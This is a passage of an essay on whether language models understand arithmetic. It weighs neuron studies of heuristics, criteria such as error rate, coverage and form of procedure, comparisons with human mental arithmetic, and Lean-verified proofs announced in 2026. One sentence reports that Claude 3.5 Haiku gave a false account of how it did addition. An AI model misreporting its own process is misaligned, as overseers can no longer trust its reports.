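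But any computation can be broken down into simple rules. A computer consists of logic gates that each follow a trivial rule, and knowing this tells us almost nothing about what the computer will do. The hypothesis becomes testable only if someone limits it, for instance by stating how many rules may contribute to an answer or how many earlier results each rule may use. This broad version also drops a distinctive part of the original claim, that the rules in a bag act in no fixed order. The 200 cases give the right sum only when they are applied in the right order.

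### From "uses heuristics" to "does not understand"

The step from "this model uses heuristics" to "this model does not understand subtraction" needs a further premise about what heuristics lack. Perhaps they fail too often, cover too few new cases or have the wrong form. These criteria rank familiar systems differently:

| System | Errors up to 300 | Longer numbers | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
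| Complete table up to 300 | None | None | One entry per problem |
| Pocket calculator | None | As many digits as fit | Algorithm |
| Person who sometimes forgets to borrow | Some | Any length, on paper | Algorithm, with slips |
| Llama3-8B | 4% | Not covered by the neuron studies | Many overlapping rules |

Error rate is the least convincing criterion for understanding because it ranks an error-free lookup table above a person who makes mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* points out that someone who forgets to carry a digit still means addition by "+". Error rates also vary widely between models with similar heuristic neurons.

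Coverage of new cases is closer to what teachers test when they give a child a sum that wasn't in the lesson. Models with similar ordinary scores can differ widely in this coverage. Barman and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 214 word problems. The larger model solved 91.6% of them and the smaller one 90.2%. Each model then had to write a general formula for a related problem and apply it to the quantities in the original one. The larger model got 86.9% of these right, but the smaller one only 72.0%. Of the 191 correct formulas the larger model wrote, it applied 181 correctly to the original quantities, but only 90 when the quantities were on the largest scale tested.

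But coverage isn't enough for understanding either. A calculator handles new sums perfectly, and few people would say it understands them. Block designed his list machine to make the same point, with a list that covers every conversation that fits into an hour.

The remaining criterion is the form of the procedure. Beckmann and Queloz value procedures in which a few principles account for many facts. This explains why the table fails, but it is hard to apply to a network. Even their main example, the network that adds modulo 113, reaches its answer by adding up many partial contributions. Judging Llama's arithmetic this way would also require knowing whether its neurons are separate rules or terms in one trigonometric sum, which is still unsettled.

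Whichever of these criteria we use, finding heuristics in a model doesn't prove that it lacks understanding. The finding better supports the narrower conclusion that the model's success depends on which rules it happens to have, so a high score on familiar problems is weak evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar ones.

### Would mental arithmetic pass the same test?

Many adults work out 226 − 68 in their heads by subtracting 70 and adding 2 instead of borrowing from column to column, and they know 6 × 7 from memory. If using shortcuts ruled out understanding, these adults would not understand arithmetic. Karlan defends such shortcuts more generally in *Reasoning with heuristics*. People who use them often reason more accurately than they would by trying to follow ideal rules, and Karlan considers this a genuine rational achievement.

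Beckmann and Queloz agree that people rely heavily on heuristics, but point out that people can override them. Someone who subtracts 68 by subtracting 70 and adding 2 can usually explain why this works. If the result looks wrong, they can redo the calculation on paper. By this standard, a shortcut counts as part of understanding if the person knows when to stop using it.

The neuron studies contain little evidence about whether models can do this. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its own addition is evidence that they cannot, although people can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. A fair comparison would test people and models under the same conditions. A model that has to produce 158 immediately should be compared with a person who has to answer without time to think, and a model that can write down its working should be compared with a person who has pencil and paper.

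Block considers what would follow if people processed information the way the list machine does. One could respond that "intelligence" refers to whatever people do, so the machine would count as intelligent. For mental arithmetic, this scenario is partly real, because people recall stored answers and use rules of thumb, and we still say that they understand. They differ from the list machine in what they can do when those methods fail.

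### One step and many steps

A language model runs through all its layers once, in a forward pass, for every token it writes. The main neuron studies examine a single forward pass, in which the model has to give the whole answer without written working or tools. Most of the models studied are small and open, and Belinkov acknowledges that interpretability has so far concentrated on simple tasks and small models.

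Writing out its steps changes what a model can do, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that could reliably handle the 200 cases of column addition could add two 100-digit numbers by writing down every digit and carry. But if it got each column right 99.9% of the time, it would get the whole sum right about 90% of the time, and at 96% per column, less than 2% of the time.

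In a similar test, Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for column addition and asked them to write down the state of the calculation after every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right, but only 39% of 35-digit sums. If the risk of error were the same at every step, 90% accuracy on five digits would imply 48% on 35, so accumulated slips could explain most of the decline. But Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero, and accumulated slips can't explain that, because the same calculation predicts 25%.

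Written steps also don't reliably show how a model gets its answer. Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but wrote a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of them.

With tools, a model can leave the arithmetic to a program, or have a program check its work. The largest achievements of 2026 used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026)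 reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers.

Even at one token per line, a model would need 17 million forward passes to write out such a proof, not counting failed attempts. Anthropic reports that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis in an earlier attempt, but had found a new related result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it.

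The findings about arithmetic therefore don't show a limit on what a model can achieve over many steps. A system could use only heuristics in each pass and still prove a theorem if it tried enough ideas and a checker rejected the bad ones. So the proofs don't show what happens within a single pass, because a model with a general algorithm for every step and a model with a large bag of heuristics could both have written them.

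The Riemann proof also complicates the link that Beckmann and Queloz draw between trust and simplicity. At 17 million lines, the proof is not simple, but mathematicians can rely on it because programs have verified each step, however Claude came up with it. Most questions people ask a model have no such checker. If someone asks whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m and gets an immediate answer, its correctness depends only on the mechanism inside the model.
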